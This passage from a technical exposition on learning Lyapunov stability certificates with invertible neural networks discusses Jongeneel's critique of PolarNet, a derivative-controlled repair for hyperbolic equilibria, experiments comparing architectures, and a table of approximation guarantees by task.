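For some tasks even the sup norm is too weak. Engineers often need to prove that a system returns to rest after a disturbance. Let the state x follow the differential equation dx/dt = f(x), with f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function is a smooth function V with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for every other x, such that every set {x : V(x) ≤ c} is compact and

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0.

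The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. V therefore keeps falling, just as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. If a Lyapunov function exists, every trajectory converges to 0, and trajectories that start close to 0 stay close. Conversely, every system with these two properties has a Lyapunov function.

The condition on the rate depends on the slope of V, which neither norm controls. *Learning Morse Lyapunov functions through invertible neural networks* (Jongeneel, 2026) adds the error ε sin(x/ε²), which is the earlier example sin(n²x)/n with n = 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the error changes values by at most 0.01 but slopes by up to 100. For the system dx/dt = −x, the function x² is a Lyapunov function with rate of change −2x². Adding this error raises the rate to about +98 at some points near x = 1, so the new function cannot be used to prove stability even though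 it is uniformly close to a Lyapunov function.

### The claim about PolarNet

Jongeneel raises this objection against Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. An ordinary network representing V can develop false minima, and the controller may steer the system into one of them. The slope of V is zero there, so V does not increase. The training loss penalises only increases, so it can fall to zero even though the system comes to rest in the wrong place.

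PolarNet avoids false minima by setting V(x) = |Ψ(x)|², where Ψ is an affine coupling flow with Ψ(0) = 0. Because Ψ is smoothly invertible whatever its weights are, 0 is the only critical point of V, and this guarantee does not rely on any approximation theorem.

The disputed claim is about which functions PolarNet can represent. Zhong and colleagues prove that a smooth positive function has the form |Ψ(x)|² for some smooth invertible Ψ if it has compact sublevel sets and a single critical point that is nondegenerate (the function is locally like a quadratic bowl). They then cite Teshima and colleagues as showing that affine coupling flows approximate such maps "to arbitrary precision", and conclude that every stabilisation task has a Lyapunov function that "can be accurately modeled by PolarNet".

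The work Jongeneel criticizes does not name a norm, and the theorem it cites is for L^p. Jongeneel reads it as claiming that L^p or sup-norm accuracy is enough to learn Lyapunov functions, which is more than it states. The objection still holds, because an accurate approximation of a Lyapunov function is of little use as a certificate if it is not itself a Lyapunov function.

Even with PolarNet's special form, a small sup-norm error does not guarantee a valid Lyapunov function. The map (x, y) → (x, y + 0.01 sin(10,000x)) is an affine coupling layer and differs from the identity by at most 0.01. For the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y, the identity gives the Lyapunov function x² + y². The coupling layer gives a function that also has a single critical point, but at some points near (0.5, 0.5) it increases along trajectories at a rate of about 49.

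The nondegeneracy condition causes a separate problem. Zhong and colleagues call it mild because an arbitrarily small change makes any critical point nondegenerate. However, the changed function may no longer decrease along trajectories. An example from Jongeneel, with one constant set to 1, is the system

dx/dt = −x³ + y, dy/dt = −x³ − y³.

The function x⁴/4 + y²/2 is a Lyapunov function for this system, with rate of change −x⁶ − y⁴. But no Lyapunov function for this system stays between two fixed positive multiples of the squared distance from the origin, even close to the origin. If δ is small enough, a trajectory that starts at (0, δ) is close to (δT, δ) after time T, so its squared distance from the origin has grown by a factor of about 1 + T². For large enough T, any function that stays between two such multiples must have increased along the trajectory. Every PolarNet function is bounded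 in this way near the origin, so PolarNet cannot certify this system, however well it approximates other functions.

Zhong and colleagues state that PolarNet is not intended for certifying an existing system. When the controller is also trained, f can adapt to V, so V need not match a function fixed in advance. In their simulation, an existing method failed to stabilise a two-dimensional system but succeeded when PolarNet replaced its Lyapunov network. They designed the experiment to show this failure, so it does not show how common such failures are.

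### Approximating the derivatives too

Jongeneel repairs the argument by using Sobolev universality, which controls derivatives as well as values. The main theorem assumes that the equilibrium is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of the system's linear approximation at 0 has real part zero. There is then a Lyapunov function of the form |φ(x)|², where φ is a diffeomorphism. For every compact neighbourhood K of 0, there is a tolerance such that if a diffeomorphism g and its first derivatives are within this tolerance of φ and its derivatives on K, then

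V(x) = |g(x) − g(0)|²

decreases along trajectories everywhere in K except at 0. In two or more dimensions, neural ODEs can provide such a g, by the derivative theorem of Ishikawa and colleagues.

Outside a small ball around 0, the original Lyapunov function decreases at a rate of at least some 2β > 0, because K is compact. A small enough error in g and its derivatives changes this rate by at most β, so the new function still decreases there. Inside the ball this bound is not enough, because the rate tends to zero at the equilibrium. But g(x) − g(0) and φ(x) agree at 0 and have nearly equal derivatives, so they differ by at most a small multiple of |x|, and the resulting error in the rate is at most a small multiple of |x|². Since the equilibrium is hyperbolic, φ can be chosen so that the original function decreases at a rate of at least a fixed positive multiple of |x|², which outweighs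 the error.

If the equilibrium is not hyperbolic but a Lyapunov function of this form exists, the theorem holds only outside a ball around 0. The ball can be arbitrarily small, but the certificate proves only that the system gets close to the equilibrium.

The tolerance depends on the unknown Lyapunov function, so we cannot compute it before training. The decrease condition must also hold at every point, but the training loss tests it only at samples. For neural ODEs, it is the only condition left to check, because the form of V guarantees the others.

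Jongeneel compared four architectures with roughly equal numbers of parameters on two planar systems. The first system spirals slowly into the origin and is not hyperbolic. Neural ODEs were compared on it with PLNet, an invertible network with fixed limits on how much it stretches distances. After training on 512 sample points, the two behaved similarly in 100 runs, and PLNet was faster. The second system is a twisted version of a linear one. In 30 runs, neural ODEs performed well, while PLNet, affine coupling flows and an ordinary network had trouble converging, although PLNet improved with looser limits on stretching. This test favours neural ODEs because the flow of a differential equation produces the twist. The experiments compare how well the architectures train, but do not test whether controlling derivatives causes the differences.

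### Guarantees by task

For each task, the table gives a guarantee that is enough and a theorem by which a suitable network or map exists.

| Task | Guarantee | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Low average loss on the training distribution | L^p under that distribution | Hornik, for bounded activations |
| Low average loss after the density grows by a factor of at most M | L^p, with an error smaller by a factor of M^(1/p) | Hornik, for bounded activations |
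| Low average loss under every distribution on a compact set | Sup norm | Leshno and colleagues |
| Correct class throughout a box around each given input | Sup norm, with an error below the target's margin | Leshno and colleagues |
| The same, with a proof by interval analysis | Accurate interval bounds on every box | Baader and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| Generated samples that converge in distribution | L^p for the generating map | Ishikawa and colleagues |
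| Generated samples that converge in total variation | Sup norm for the map and L^1 for its first derivatives | Ishikawa and colleagues |
| Stability certificate for a given system | Sup norm for the map and its first derivatives | Jongeneel, for hyperbolic equilibria |
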